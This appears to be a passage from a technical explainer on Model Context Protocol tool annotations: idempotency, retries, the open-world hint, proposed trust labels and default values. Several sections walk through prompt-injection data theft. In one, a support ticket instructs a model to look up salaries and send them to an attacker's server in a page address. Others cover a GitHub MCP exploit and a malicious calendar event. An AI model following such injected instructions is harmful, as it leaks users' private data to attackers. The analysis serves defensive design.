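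Databases have dealt with uncertain outcomes for decades, but there the uncertainty is temporary because the participating systems run a recovery procedure and agree on what happened. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a third-party tool runs no such procedure with its caller, so the outcome remains unknown until the tool offers some way to find out. Their paper derives these anomalies from definitions and short examples and leaves formal proofs to future work. It shows that the failures are possible but does not measure how often they occur.

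### Idempotency keys and the missing status query

Trofimov and Novikov consider `idempotentHint` too weak to rule out even duplicated effects in general, partly because it supplies no *idempotency key*. They rate MCP's annotations as offering limited support against A1 and none against A2 or A3.

An idempotency key is a unique string that the caller attaches to a request. The server records the key together with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the recorded outcome and doesn't perform the operation again. The caller uses a new key only for a new operation.

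Idempotency keys let a tool distinguish a retry from a new request with the same arguments. Suppose somebody buys two coffees on the same morning and asks an assistant to pay €4 to the same café each time. The two calls have identical arguments, but both payments should go through. A tool that treated identical calls as repeats would be idempotent, but it would skip the second payment. With keys, each payment gets its own key, and a retry after a timeout reuses the key of the payment it repeats.

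A developer can add a key to an MCP tool as an ordinary argument. The tool is then idempotent in the schema's sense, since "the same arguments" now includes the same key. But Trofimov and Novikov observe that the server can declare the key only in the tool's input schema, where clients have no standard way to recognize it. The model fills in the arguments, so it would normally have to generate the key. If it generates the call again after a timeout, it may well produce a different key, and the server will accept a second payment.

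Their other objection is that the hint gives the caller no way to learn the outcome of the first call. A status query would let the caller check whether payment 123 exists before doing anything else. Repeating an idempotent call can sometimes serve the same purpose, but only if the user still wants the effect. If the first payment failed and the user has since decided to cancel the order, repeating the call would make a payment the user no longer wants.

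The response to a repeated call can also be ambiguous. If `delete_file` times out and the second call returns "file not found", the first call may have worked, or the path may have been wrong from the start. The second call does no further damage, but the user can't be sure that the confidential file is gone.

Tasks, now an optional extension for long jobs, offer part of what is missing. The server returns a durable handle that the client uses to check the job's status. According to Trofimov and Novikov, this moves the uncertainty one request earlier, because the response containing the handle can also get lost. Cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has already done.

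The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the protocol as a whole, warning that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". Responsibility then falls on client-side developers, who, according to the guidance, may implement it badly or overlook it.

That much is correct, and `idempotentHint` doesn't alter it, since the server can set the hint without changing how the tool behaves. The passage is less convincing when it says that MCP leaves idempotency to the specifications for message queues and for JSON-RPC, MCP's message format. JSON-RPC has no rule about repeated requests, and its request IDs are for matching responses to requests. MCP's standard transports don't require a message queue either. In practice, only the tool's developer or the payment service behind the tool can reliably prevent a double payment.

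In a section on session security, the NSA warns that an attacker could capture a valid message and send it again. It recommends that messages include an expiry time and data that helps the recipient detect replays. The same data could also detect an honest client's retry. The server should reject an attacker's copy, but it should tell an honest client that its first attempt worked.

### Repeats that the hint doesn't cover

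The definition applies only to calls with "the same arguments". Software that resends a request after a timeout can easily copy the arguments exactly, but a language model often won't. For some failures, the Model Context Protocol tools page even recommends that clients pass the tool's error messages to the model, which can then "retry with adjusted parameters". This is useful when a date was in the wrong format.

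Retrying a call with changed arguments is risky when the error arrives after the tool has already done something. Suppose a model asks for a folder called "Smith 2026", gets an error because a later step failed, and tries again with "Smith (2026)". The tool creates folders only if they don't exist yet, so its idempotent hint is accurate, but the user still ends up with two folders because calls with different arguments are different calls under the protocol. A host can reduce the risk by retrying timed-out calls itself, with the original arguments, before involving the model.

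Another person or program may also change the same data between two identical calls. Suppose a call to set a product's price to €20 succeeds, but the response gets lost. A colleague then raises the price to €25. When the client repeats its call, it overwrites the colleague's change and sets the price back to €20. Setting the price is idempotent if nothing else changes it between calls, which the definition seems to assume. A server can guard against this problem by requiring the record's version number as an argument and refusing the call if the record has changed since that version.

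The two calls may even overlap if the first is slow and the client sends the second before the server finishes. If a tool checks that a folder doesn't exist before creating it, both calls can pass the check before either creates the folder. Whether this produces duplicates depends on how the developer wrote the tool, and a developer who tested only one call at a time might never notice.

The definition also doesn't address a call that stops halfway. This matters more now that, under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. A lost mobile connection could therefore interrupt a call. Suppose a tool copies an order to an archive and then deletes the original. After a complete run, a second call finds no order and does nothing, so the tool looks idempotent. But if a dropped connection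 stops the tool between the two steps, the order exists in both places, and a repeated call may add another copy to the archive. For the hint to be accurate in practice, the tool would have to check for an earlier copy or perform both steps as a unit.

### Calls that the server asks the client to repeat

Since the July 2026 revision, clients also repeat calls when nothing has gone wrong. A server that needs more information in the middle of a call can no longer keep the call open and send its own request to the client. It has to end the call and ask the client to come back. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the exchange, which for a tool that deletes files could look like this:

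1. The client calls the tool with the paths of three files.
2. The server returns a question, such as "Delete 3 files?", and usually a string called `requestState`. The string holds whatever the server needs to resume, and the client must not interpret or change it.
3. The host shows the question to the user, who agrees.
4. The client sends the original call again with the same arguments, the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`, under a new request ID.
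5. The server deletes the files and returns the result.

`idempotentHint` does not apply to this exchange. The server has requested the repeat, so the client should send it even if the hint is false. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby library sends the repeat automatically once the application's developer has supplied code to handle the server's requests for input.

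The server's developer is responsible for making this repetition safe. Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that older server code could pause in the middle of a function and wait for the user. Under the new pattern, the function returns and later restarts from the top. Suppose a tool creates a draft invoice and then asks whether to send it. If the developer moves the old code over unchanged, the second call creates a second draft. The developer could store the draft's number in `requestState`, or create nothing until the user has answered. Waiting is more robust because the specification warns servers not to assume that the client will ever come back. If the tool creates the draft first, a user who closes the application without answering leaves a stray draft behind.

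A malicious client could alter the returned string to skip the confirmation or substitute another file, so the specification requires servers to treat the string as if it came from an attacker. If the string affects what the server does, the server must be able to detect tampering. The specification also recommends tying the string to the user and the original request, and making it expire quickly.

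None of this stops a client from sending the same valid string twice within the permitted time. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* connects this with the NSA's warning, because resuming a call is a retry. The specification makes servers responsible for enforcing single use where an operation needs it. Körbächer recommends a one-time identifier for destructive operations, so the server has to store the identifiers it has accepted. Much of the revision was about making servers work without such storage, but he considers it acceptable here because only some tools need it.

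A one-time identifier of this kind could also work as an idempotency key. Suppose the user approves a payment, the client sends the second call, and the connection breaks. If the client repeats that call with the same `requestState`, the server can look up the identifier and return the recorded outcome without paying again. The client software copies the string exactly, so the model can't reword it. The specification also allows a server to return a `requestState` without asking the user anything, so a payment tool could issue a key this way with one extra round trip. The protection fails if the client starts again from the first call, because the server then issues a new identifier and can't connect the two payments.

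## What the open-world hint says and why outside contact matters

`openWorldHint` indicates whether a tool interacts with outside parties, while the other three hints describe what a call does to the tool's environment. A web search deletes nothing, and repeating it changes nothing, but each search sends the user's words to another company and brings back text that strangers wrote.

### The definition

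In the schema, `openWorldHint: true` means that a tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities, and `false` means that the tool's "domain of interaction is closed". The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# repeats this wording. The schema's examples are a web search tool, whose world is open, and a memory tool, whose world is not. A memory tool deals only with its own store, where it saves notes for the model, such as the user's preferred airline, and retrieves them in later conversations.

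As with `destructiveHint`, `true` means only that a call may have the effect, here contact with outside systems, while `false` means that no call ever will. So a tool that reads local documents but occasionally downloads a missing font is open-world.

The schema doesn't define "external" or "closed", and a tool can fit both descriptions. The `get_weather` tool contacts an external weather service, but always the same one. Newer Model Context Protocol documentation for C# describes the open world as "an unpredictable or dynamic set of entities" and the alternative as closed and well-defined. On that wording, a developer could argue that `get_weather` is closed because the service it contacts is known in advance. Most developers would probably call it open because the service is on the internet.

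Unlike `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`, `openWorldHint` still has meaning when a tool is read-only, because a tool that changes nothing can still contact outsiders. *Add documentation for tool annotations*, a 2025 change to the official documentation, includes two read-only tools, an open-world `web_search` and a closed-world calculator. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, about 40% of tools were read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, though mostly because of one publisher.

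### What comes in

Text from outside is a risk because the model may follow instructions in it. Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything a model reads ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the units of text it processes. That sequence includes both the user's request and the web page the user asked about, and models can't reliably distinguish which instructions deserve more weight. If the page contains an instruction to email the user's private data to a stranger, the model will very likely follow it.

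It is only a chance because a model doesn't always respond the same way. A developer can lower the odds by telling the model in advance to ignore such instructions, but attackers can rephrase them in endless ways. Willison coined the term *prompt injection* for this problem.

`openWorldHint` can alert the host, which could then check the tool's output or become stricter about later calls. It doesn't make the model more resistant to malicious content. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers pointed out that the annotations contain no instruction for a model to ignore a malicious calendar entry.

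### What goes out

A read-only tool can leak data because it has to send a request to read anything, and the model writes part of that request. This would apply to a `fetch_page` tool that downloads a web page and returns the text.

1. An earlier tool has returned the user's salary, so the model has it in its context.
2. Hidden instructions in some other text tell the model to open a page on the attacker's server, with the salary at the end of the address. The model calls `fetch_page` with an address ending in `?salary=84000`.
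3. The tool requests the page. The address is part of the request, so the attacker's server receives the salary and can record it.
4. The server returns an ordinary page, perhaps a recipe, and the tool passes it on to the model.

`readOnlyHint: true` is accurate for this tool, since it changed nothing except perhaps an access log. The hint covers only changes, so it doesn't indicate whether data stays secret. `idempotentHint` doesn't help either, since a retry sends the salary again.

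`fetch_page` and a web search tool have the same `openWorldHint`, but how bad a leak can get depends on who chooses the recipient. The model chooses which server `fetch_page` contacts, so an attacker who controls the model's instructions can direct it to their own server. A web search tool always sends the query to the same search company. A salary in the query has still left the user's computer, but the attacker would need some way to get it from that company.

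Willison calls the possible ways for data to get out almost limitless. His examples are an API request, loading an image and giving the user a link to click. `openWorldHint` may not cover the link, because the tool that produces it doesn't need network access. A developer could honestly declare a closed domain for a tool that only formats text, but the tool could still return a link with the salary in it, and the data would leave when the user clicked.

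### Who reacts

Outsiders may also act on something before the user takes it back. Trofimov and Novikov, whose first three anomalies arise from calls with unknown outcomes, call their eighth *phantom compensation* (A8). Compensation is the database term for an action that undoes an earlier one. Their example is an offer to a supplier:

1. The program sends the offer, an effect they call *e*.
2. The supplier sees *e* and acts on it. Suppose it buys material for the order. This is a second effect, *x*, which depends on *e*.
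3. The program withdraws the offer, and the withdrawal neutralizes *e*.
4. The supplier still has the material, so *x* survives.

Every step here succeeded, including the withdrawal. The program could try to return material it had bought itself, but none of its calls produced *x*, so it has nothing to undo. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that only prevention works, which means controlling whether and when outsiders can see an effect. For example, a tool could hold the offer for ten minutes, or the host could ask the user before sending it.

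Prevention isn't always possible. For example, an agent that negotiates for its user has to make an offer to find out how the other side will react. Trofimov and Novikov compare six agent systems, none of which controls outside reactions.

They also find that MCP's annotations can't express the control that would rule out A8. `openWorldHint: true` indicates that a tool may reach outsiders, but not whether they will see the effect, how soon, or whether the tool can delay it. A value of `false` isn't much reassurance either. If a tool writes a wrong price into an internal product database, a salesperson may quote it to a customer before anybody corrects it. This third risk is mostly limited to tools that change something, whereas the first two also apply to read-only tools.

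### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data from an AI agent, by which he means a language model that uses tools:

- **Access to private data.** He notes that this is one of the most common reasons to give a model tools at all.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** This includes any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model.
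- **The ability to communicate externally** in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

The attack requires all three. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted content the attacker can't instruct the model, and without an outward channel the attacker can't get the data out. An agent with only two can still do damage, because hidden instructions might get it to delete files even if it can't send data anywhere. A host that used the trifecta as a general safety test would miss this kind of sabotage, since the trifecta only covers theft.

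A single tool can supply more than one part. An email tool gives access to private messages, and anyone who knows the address can send it untrusted content. Willison imagines a message asking the assistant to forward the user's password reset emails to the sender and then delete them from the inbox. He also cites an exploit against GitHub's MCP server, which supplied all three parts by itself. The server could read public issues that an attacker may have filed, access private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

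Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A vendor can do that for its own product, but MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor is responsible for how they work together. Willison is also suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since in web security that is a failing grade. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

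That is a lot to ask, because many people want an assistant that reads their email and looks things up on the web, and such an assistant already has all three parts. Hosts therefore have a reason to watch for dangerous combinations and step in only at the risky moment, if they can recognize it. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

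### A session with three tools

Suppose an employee of a software company has connected three read-only tools to a chat application. The `openWorldHint` values below follow the literal reading, in which a database the company runs is closed.

| Tool | `openWorldHint` | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `query_payroll` looks up salaries in a company database | false | Yes | No | No |
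| `read_ticket` retrieves a customer's support request | false | Some | Yes | No |
| `fetch_page` downloads any web page | true | No | Yes | Yes |

An attacker posing as a customer files a ticket with a harmless question about invoices, followed by instructions for the model to look up the support team's salaries and open a certain page with the figures in the URL. When an employee asks for a summary of new tickets, the model calls `read_ticket`, then `query_payroll`, then `fetch_page`. If the host lets read-only tools run without approval, the employee sees no approval prompt.

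`openWorldHint` correctly singles out `fetch_page`, but it is less clear how the host should respond. In the blog post's example, a client scrutinizes an open-world tool's output for untrusted content. In this session, the host would inspect the attacker's page only after the salaries had gone out. The harmful instructions came in through `read_ticket`, whose output the host had no reason to check. Some hosts may also look more closely before the call. OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI may do so, depending on its approval policy, according to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026).

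The post also suggests that a client could detect when a session mixes closed-world tools for data access with open-world tools for communication. That rule would flag this session, but it would also flag one that combines a calculator with a web search, because the hints don't distinguish a closed-world tool that returns salaries from one that adds numbers.

In MCP's own reference server, for example, the `get-sum` tool adds numbers, while the `get-env` tool returns the server's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. Both tools have the same four hints in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026): read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and closed. The values are correct for both, but only `get-env` returns output that would be useful to an attacker.

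The rule would miss a session whose only tool is webmail. Webmail is open-world and can supply all three parts of the trifecta without being combined with a closed tool.

Another policy in the post is to block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. This would stop the call to `fetch_page`, but the host would have to learn from some other source that payroll data is private. A company can configure that for its own tools, but the makers of a general-purpose chat application can't do it for every server a user might install.

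The post quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who wants separate labels for tools that read private data, are exposed to untrusted content or can send data out. The reader also wants software that never allows all three in the same chain of actions. Those labels would fill in the last three columns of the table. `openWorldHint` combines exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out, and it doesn't cover access to private data.

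### Customers' text in a company database

The table lists `read_ticket` as closed because the 2025 documentation gives a database as its example of a closed system and the web as its example of an open one. But customers wrote the tickets, and anybody can become a customer, so the content is as untrustworthy as a web page even though the tool's domain is closed.

GitHub has the same problem on a larger scale. *Add open world hints for tools* (omgitsads, 2025) proposed marking about 60 read-only tools in GitHub's MCP server as open-world because they return user-written text. Clients could then warn people that the content may be untrusted and ask before making the call. Sam Morrow of GitHub, who reviewed the change, considered it important but asked whether it should cover project boards, which he thought might exist only inside paying organizations.

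omgitsads replied that a project's title and description can contain any text, and that this was separate from whether the content was trusted. Otherwise, one could have the same argument about every repository, including private ones to which somebody has invited the user. This is a little hard to reconcile with the purpose of the change, which was to warn about untrusted content. The practical point is sound, though. The same tool lists a company's private projects and a stranger's public ones, and it has only one value for both.

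Other developers set the hint according to where the system a tool contacts is located. StackOne, which connects agents to other companies' software, marks all its tools as open-world, including one that lists tickets, because they call outside APIs. Outreach does the same because its tools reach Outreach's own backend. Nuri's post on the hints also shows an open-world tool that lists the software installed on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that an organization may well run itself.

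So `read_ticket` would be open-world if the test is who wrote the text. If the test is where the text is stored, it would be open-world only when an outside provider stores the tickets. Authorship is the more useful test for a host worried about prompt injection, but very few tools would count as closed under it. Arcjet's *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection* points out that even the company's own request data contains text from attackers, who control parts of the requests they send, such as the path and headers. If nearly every tool is open-world, the hint no longer helps a host decide which ones to watch.

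### A mail server inside the company

Whether a mail tool counts as open-world depends on what counts as external. The maintainers wrote in March 2026 that `openWorldHint` is the hint most sensitive to deployment, because the boundary moves with the server's location. For one server, everything inside the company's network may count as internal, while for another only the computer it runs on does. A mail server in the company's own data center is internal by the first definition and external by the second.

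For a tool that uses a company mail server, the right `openWorldHint` value depends more on who can use the server than on where it is. If the server delivers messages only between employees, there is a fair case for `openWorldHint: false`. But most company mail servers also accept messages from the internet, so a tool that reads the inbox will return text from strangers. A tool that can send messages only to colleagues' addresses may appear closed, but a message can still leave the company if a colleague automatically forwards their mail to a private account. The tool's developer has no way to know about such forwarding.

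For doubtful cases, the maintainers say the safest approach is to treat anything a tool's author considers external as a potential source of untrusted content. This is sensible for incoming text, but it gives no guidance on outgoing data and leaves the author with the difficult question of what counts as external. An author who is unsure whether the mail server is external can leave the hint out, and the client should then assume that the tool is open-world.

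### A local file from the web

Suppose a user downloads a PDF from an unfamiliar website and later asks an assistant to summarize it. The tool that reads the file accesses only the local disk, so its domain is closed by the schema's wording. But the PDF may contain the same hidden instructions as the website it came from.

MCP's official filesystem server marks `read_file` as read-only but does not set `openWorldHint`, according to *Request*, an issue that lists the server's annotations. A client that follows the specification must therefore treat a local read as open-world. This protects against the PDF better than a literally correct `false` would, though probably by accident.

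The hint describes the tool and doesn't show whether the file it reads is dangerous. A host could mark a session as suspect whenever an open-world tool runs, but none has run here, because the file was downloaded a week earlier in a browser, which has no MCP hints. The same problem affects the memory tool, which the schema gives as an example of a closed domain. If a malicious page causes the model to save a note, the memory tool will return that note in a later conversation.

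### A tool that asks another model

Some tools pass a question to a second language model. If another company runs that model, `true` is easy to justify because the question leaves the user's computer and may contain private details. If the model runs on the same machine without network access, the domain is closed because the model is a single known program. Its answers may be unpredictable, but the newer C# wording refers to an unpredictable set of *entities*, not unpredictable output. If somebody later gives that model a web search tool, `openWorldHint: false` would become wrong even though the first tool hasn't changed.

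One tool in the reference server uses *sampling*, in which the server requests that the host run a language model for it. olaservo marks this tool as open-world because it triggers an external API. Another tool uses *elicitation*, in which the server sends the user a question through the host, and olaservo marks it as closed. In an automated review of the change, Anthropic's Claude noted that the user could count as an external entity, but defended setting the hint to `false`, arguing that elicitation is a basic MCP feature, not a call to an outside system.

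The same argument would make the sampling tool closed, since sampling is also an MCP feature and its request also goes through the host. The difference must be that the host will often send the text on to a model provider. That distinction is reasonable, but it requires the server's author to guess what the host will do. If the host uses a local model, `true` is overcautious.

### The reasons of 2025 and the account of 2026

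According to the 2025 documentation, annotations supply information for the user interface without affecting what the model reads, help clients categorize and present tools, convey possible side effects, and support the design of approval screens. For `openWorldHint`, the documentation tells tool authors to indicate whether a tool interacts with a closed or an open system. It doesn't explain what a client should do with this information, and it doesn't mention prompt injection or data theft.

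In a more specific account from March 2026, the maintainers wrote that `openWorldHint`, unlike the other three hints, is about where a tool reaches and what its output might bring back. They said this matters "after the call as much as before", and suggested that a client could scrutinize the output and flag that the call has crossed a trust boundary.

The use after the call is best treated as the maintainers' later interpretation of the hint, rather than part of its original design. Willison published his post on the trifecta in June 2025, three months after the hint became part of the protocol. Prompt injection was already well known, and he lists attacks of this type from as early as April 2023, so the designers could have had it in mind. But the documented reasons fit a simpler purpose equally well, such as showing users which tools go online. The documentation is also fairly weak evidence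 of what the designers thought because, according to its commit message, it was generated with Claude Code.

### Proposals to split or supplement the hint

Dumbris objects that `openWorldHint` conflates "two fundamentally different risks", reading untrusted input and sending data out. Discussion 2382, the source of `reversibleHint`, would address this by adding an `egressHint` for tools that can transmit data outside and a `sensitiveHint` for tools that access or return data such as credentials and financial records. In the session above, `fetch_page` would have `egressHint` and `query_payroll` would have `sensitiveHint`. Neither hint covers untrusted input, so whether `read_ticket` is marked as returning untrusted text would still depend on how the tool's author interprets "open world".

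Three formal proposals address some of the same issues. The maintainers' post lists two of them, SEP-1561 and SEP-1560, only by name, so the gaps given for those two are inferences from their names.

| Proposal | Gap | Status in March 2026 | On the Interest Group's list of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Hints describe a tool, not the data that passes through it | Draft | Yes, still a draft |
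| SEP-1561, `unsafeOutputHint` | A closed tool can return dangerous text | Proposal | No |
| SEP-1560, `secretHint` | No hint covers access to secrets | Proposal | No |

The Model Context Protocol charter says its list is not exhaustive, so the absence of the two smaller proposals doesn't mean they were rejected. None of the three proposals had changed the protocol by late July 2026, when Trofimov and Novikov took their census, and the annotations still had only the original four hints.

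`unsafeOutputHint` would presumably be true for `read_ticket`, which would give the host a reason to check the tickets. `secretHint` could distinguish `get-env` from `get-sum`. Both hints would be simple for server authors to set, but like `openWorldHint`, they would be fixed for each tool. The tool that reads a local file would therefore need the same value for a downloaded PDF and the user's own shopping list.

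Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, the more ambitious proposal, in response to gaps their companies had found while running MCP in production. It would let a server label each result with details such as how sensitive the data is, whether it is private, whether it comes from the open world and whether it shows signs of malicious activity. If the server knows where each file came from, `read_file` could then label a downloaded PDF differently from a shopping list.

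The labels would apply for the rest of the session. Under the rules Dumbris describes, sensitivity can rise but never fall, a yes/no label stays true once any result sets it, and the record of sources keeps growing. In the example, the ticket would mark the session as containing outside content, and the payroll lookup would raise its sensitivity. When the model then tried to call `fetch_page`, the labels would show that the session contained both private data and untrusted text, and the host could stop the call or ask the employee.

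A session that can only become more suspect will probably reach the highest level if it lasts long enough. An employee who keeps one conversation open all day might read a single customer email at nine o'clock and then get an approval prompt for every web page after that. It would be sensible to start a new conversation for each task, but people may just approve everything.

Microsoft separates the same risks in its developer documentation on labeling content for AI applications. One label marks integrity as trusted or untrusted, and the other marks confidentiality as public, private or, for the most sensitive data, tied to a user's identity. A tool can refuse calls that untrusted content has prompted, or the application can ask a person instead. Two labels describe a ticket better than one yes/no value because a ticket can be both untrusted and private. But they don't settle every case.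 Microsoft lists an internal database as trusted and the text of an issue as untrusted, and a ticket database fits both examples.

Code for SEP-1913 is at an early stage. The day after the blog post appeared, the maintainers created a repository for experiments, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026). A first contribution, kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, lets a Python server declare what kind of data a tool handles, such as health records or credentials, and where its inputs and outputs go. It includes an example of a clinic with eight labeled tools and a demonstration with several agents in which the labels prevent a leak. The contributor tested these examples with prepared servers and clients, which shows that software can process the labels. It is harder to know whether thousands of independent server authors would fill them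 in correctly, since they already have so much trouble with one boolean.

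## Default values and the meaning of the hints taken together

A server can leave out any of the four hints, and many servers leave out all of them. The schema therefore defines a default for each hint, which the client should assume when the hint is missing.

| Hint | Default | What the client is to assume |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool may modify its environment |
| `destructiveHint` | true | It may delete or overwrite something |
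| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating a call may have a further effect |
| `openWorldHint` | true | It may interact with outside parties |

Two defaults are true and two are false, but all four are cautious. A client that applies them must treat an unannotated calculator the same way as a tool that wipes disks. The maintainers call the defaults "deliberately cautious" in the Model Context Protocol blog post.

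In computer security, a rule of this kind is called a *fail-safe default*. The classic account of the principle, from 1975, applies it to information access, where nobody gets access unless a rule allows it. The main argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to give a colleague access to a file, the colleague complains and gets access the same day. If everyone has access by default, nobody complains when the administrator forgets to exclude someone, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

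The same argument applies to MCP. An author who forgets `readOnlyHint: true` on a lookup tool causes needless confirmation prompts, which users notice and report. If the defaults were optimistic, an author who forgot `destructiveHint: true` on a deletion tool might not learn of the mistake until a user lost a file.

The parallel is limited because an access control system denies access, while an MCP default only changes what the client should assume about the tool. The specification only recommends confirmation prompts, so a host can make that assumption and still run the call without confirmation.

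### From 81 signatures to ten meanings

A tool's *signature* is the pattern of its four hints as sent, each of them true, false or omitted. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 signatures, and Trofimov and Novikov found 66 of them in use. A client that follows the schema needs far fewer distinctions:

1. It replaces each omitted hint with its default. Every hint is now true or false, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.
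2. It drops the hints that have no meaning. When `readOnlyHint` is true, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` don't apply, so the eight read-only combinations shrink to two, an open-world one and a closed one.
3. It keeps the other eight combinations, because all of their hints apply. Together with the two read-only ones, that makes ten meanings.

| Meaning | Fewest hints that express it | Signatures |
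|---|---|---|
| Read-only, open | `readOnlyHint: true` | 18 |
| Read-only, closed | `readOnlyHint: true`, `openWorldHint: false` | 9 |
| Destructive, not idempotent, open | none | 16 |
| Destructive, not idempotent, closed | `openWorldHint: false` | 8 |
| Destructive, idempotent, open | `idempotentHint: true` | 8 |
| Destructive, idempotent, closed | `idempotentHint: true`, `openWorldHint: false` | 4 |
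| Additive, not idempotent, open | `destructiveHint: false` | 8 |
| Additive, not idempotent, closed | `destructiveHint: false`, `openWorldHint: false` | 4 |
| Additive, idempotent, open | `destructiveHint: false`, `idempotentHint: true` | 4 |
| Additive, idempotent, closed | `destructiveHint: false`, `idempotentHint: true`, `openWorldHint: false` | 2 |

"Destructive" here means that the tool may make destructive updates. The third row is the meaning of a tool with no annotations. A server can express it in 16 ways, because it can either omit each of the four hints or set it to its default (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). So 16 of the 81 signatures, about a fifth, mean the same as having no annotations. The first row has 18 signatures because `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` can each take any of their three states there without changing the meaning (1 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 18).

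Three hints are enough to express any combination of behaviors. The `delete_file` definition in the first section includes all four, but two of them repeat the defaults. A client that applies the defaults would treat the tool the same way if the definition included only `idempotentHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`. Writing out all four is still usually worthwhile, because people also read these definitions and not every client applies the defaults.

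The blog post advises authors to set `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false` wherever they are accurate. All three differ from the defaults, so setting them is not redundant. The advice omits `idempotentHint: true`, the only other non-default value, so an author who sets only the three recommended values can express six of the ten meanings.

A program needs to apply the default values before it checks the schema's condition for `destructiveHint`, which is `readOnlyHint == false`. In Model Context Protocol's Python types, an omitted hint has the value `None`, which is not equal to `False`. A developer who copies the condition into a program without applying the defaults first would therefore ignore `destructiveHint: true` on any tool that omits `readOnlyHint`. The user would get no warning about the tool, even though its author had explicitly marked it as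 destructive.

A tool's hints can also contradict each other, as when it has both `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: true`. Under the schema, the second hint is meaningless and the tool counts as read-only. But a developer who set both must have made a mistake with one of them, and the client can't tell which. Ignoring the schema here and prompting the user would be safer.

### Tools with only some of the hints

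A tool whose only hint is `readOnlyHint: false` has one of the 16 signatures that leave every default unchanged. As far as the client can tell, the tool may also be destructive and open-world, even though the author may have meant only that it writes something. If the tool only adds rows to a local table, the author also needs to set `destructiveHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false`.

If the only hint is `idempotentHint: true`, the client can retry a failed call, but it still has to assume that the call may delete something and may interact with external systems. These assumptions suit a tool that deletes a record from an online service by its ID, but they badly misrepresent a currency converter whose author set only this hint because repeated calls are harmless.

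A tool whose only hint is `destructiveHint: false` counts as additive, non-idempotent and open-world. By the schema's wording, this describes `send_email` fully and accurately. Setting the same hint on a lookup tool is an understandable mistake, since a lookup isn't destructive. But the client still treats the tool as one that writes, so a host that prompts before every write will prompt before the lookup. The author should have set `readOnlyHint: true`, which makes `destructiveHint` unnecessary.

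### Omitted and explicit values

A client that applies the defaults treats an omitted `destructiveHint` the same as one set to true. But an explicit `true` suggests that somebody considered the tool and found that it may destroy data, while an omitted hint gives no information about the tool. A host could show "This tool may delete data" when the hint is explicitly true and "No information on whether this tool deletes data" when it is omitted. Users are more likely to read the stronger warning if they see it only when there is a reason for it.

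The evidence is weaker than it looks, because many tool authors never choose the values. Trofimov and Novikov separate omitted values from explicit ones in their census, but they warn that the presence of a field is little evidence that anyone chose its value. One publisher's template accounted for most of the fully annotated tools.

Not all software libraries preserve the difference between an omitted hint and an explicit one. The official C# library stores each hint as true, false or null. The Model Context Protocol reference page gives the value that clients should assume for null, but the client's developer has to apply it. Docs.rs' *Struct ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the Rust library tower-mcp, shows the four hints as plain booleans with the schema's defaults in the comments. A plain boolean has no third state for an omitted hint, so a program that stores hints this way loses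 the difference. If a tool's author omits all four hints, a proxy that stores them this way may pass the defaults on to other clients as if the author had set them.

Filling in the defaults is safe if the library fills in the right ones. In many programming languages, an unset boolean is false, and a missing value counts as false in a condition. That matches the defaults of `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, but `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` default to true. A Python client that shows a warning `if annotations.destructive_hint` would show none for a tool that omits the hint, and so would treat a tool of unknown behavior as additive. This mistake is easy to make, and it is hard to notice because the client works correctly for every tool with explicit hints.

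### One value for every possible call

Each hint defaults to its cautious value, which means only that some call may have the effect, so no number of harmless calls can refute it. The reassuring value means that no call has the effect, and a single counterexample is enough to refute that.

The hints are least informative for the most flexible tools. A shell tool runs any command the model writes, so it can list a folder, erase it, append a line to a file or upload the file to an outside server. All four defaults are accurate for such a tool, and its author adds no information by setting the annotations explicitly. The host receives the same hints whether a command prints the date or deletes the user's home folder.

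Many tools have an argument that selects the operation. Suppose `manage_files` works only in one local folder and has an `action` argument that can be "read", "append" or "delete".

| | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "read" alone | true | no meaning | no meaning | false |
| "append" alone | false | false | false | false |
| "delete" alone | false | true | true | false |
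| The whole tool | false | true | false | false |

The author fills in the last row by choosing the cautious value for each hint if any action requires it. Together, these values describe a destructive tool that isn't safe to retry, which overstates the danger of all three actions. Appending is risky to repeat but destroys nothing, and deleting a file twice is no worse than deleting it once.

As with the database tool, the author can avoid this by splitting the tool into `read_file`, `append_to_file` and `delete_file`, but the model then has a longer list of tools to read and choose from. Splitting doesn't help with a shell, because nobody can list all the commands in advance.

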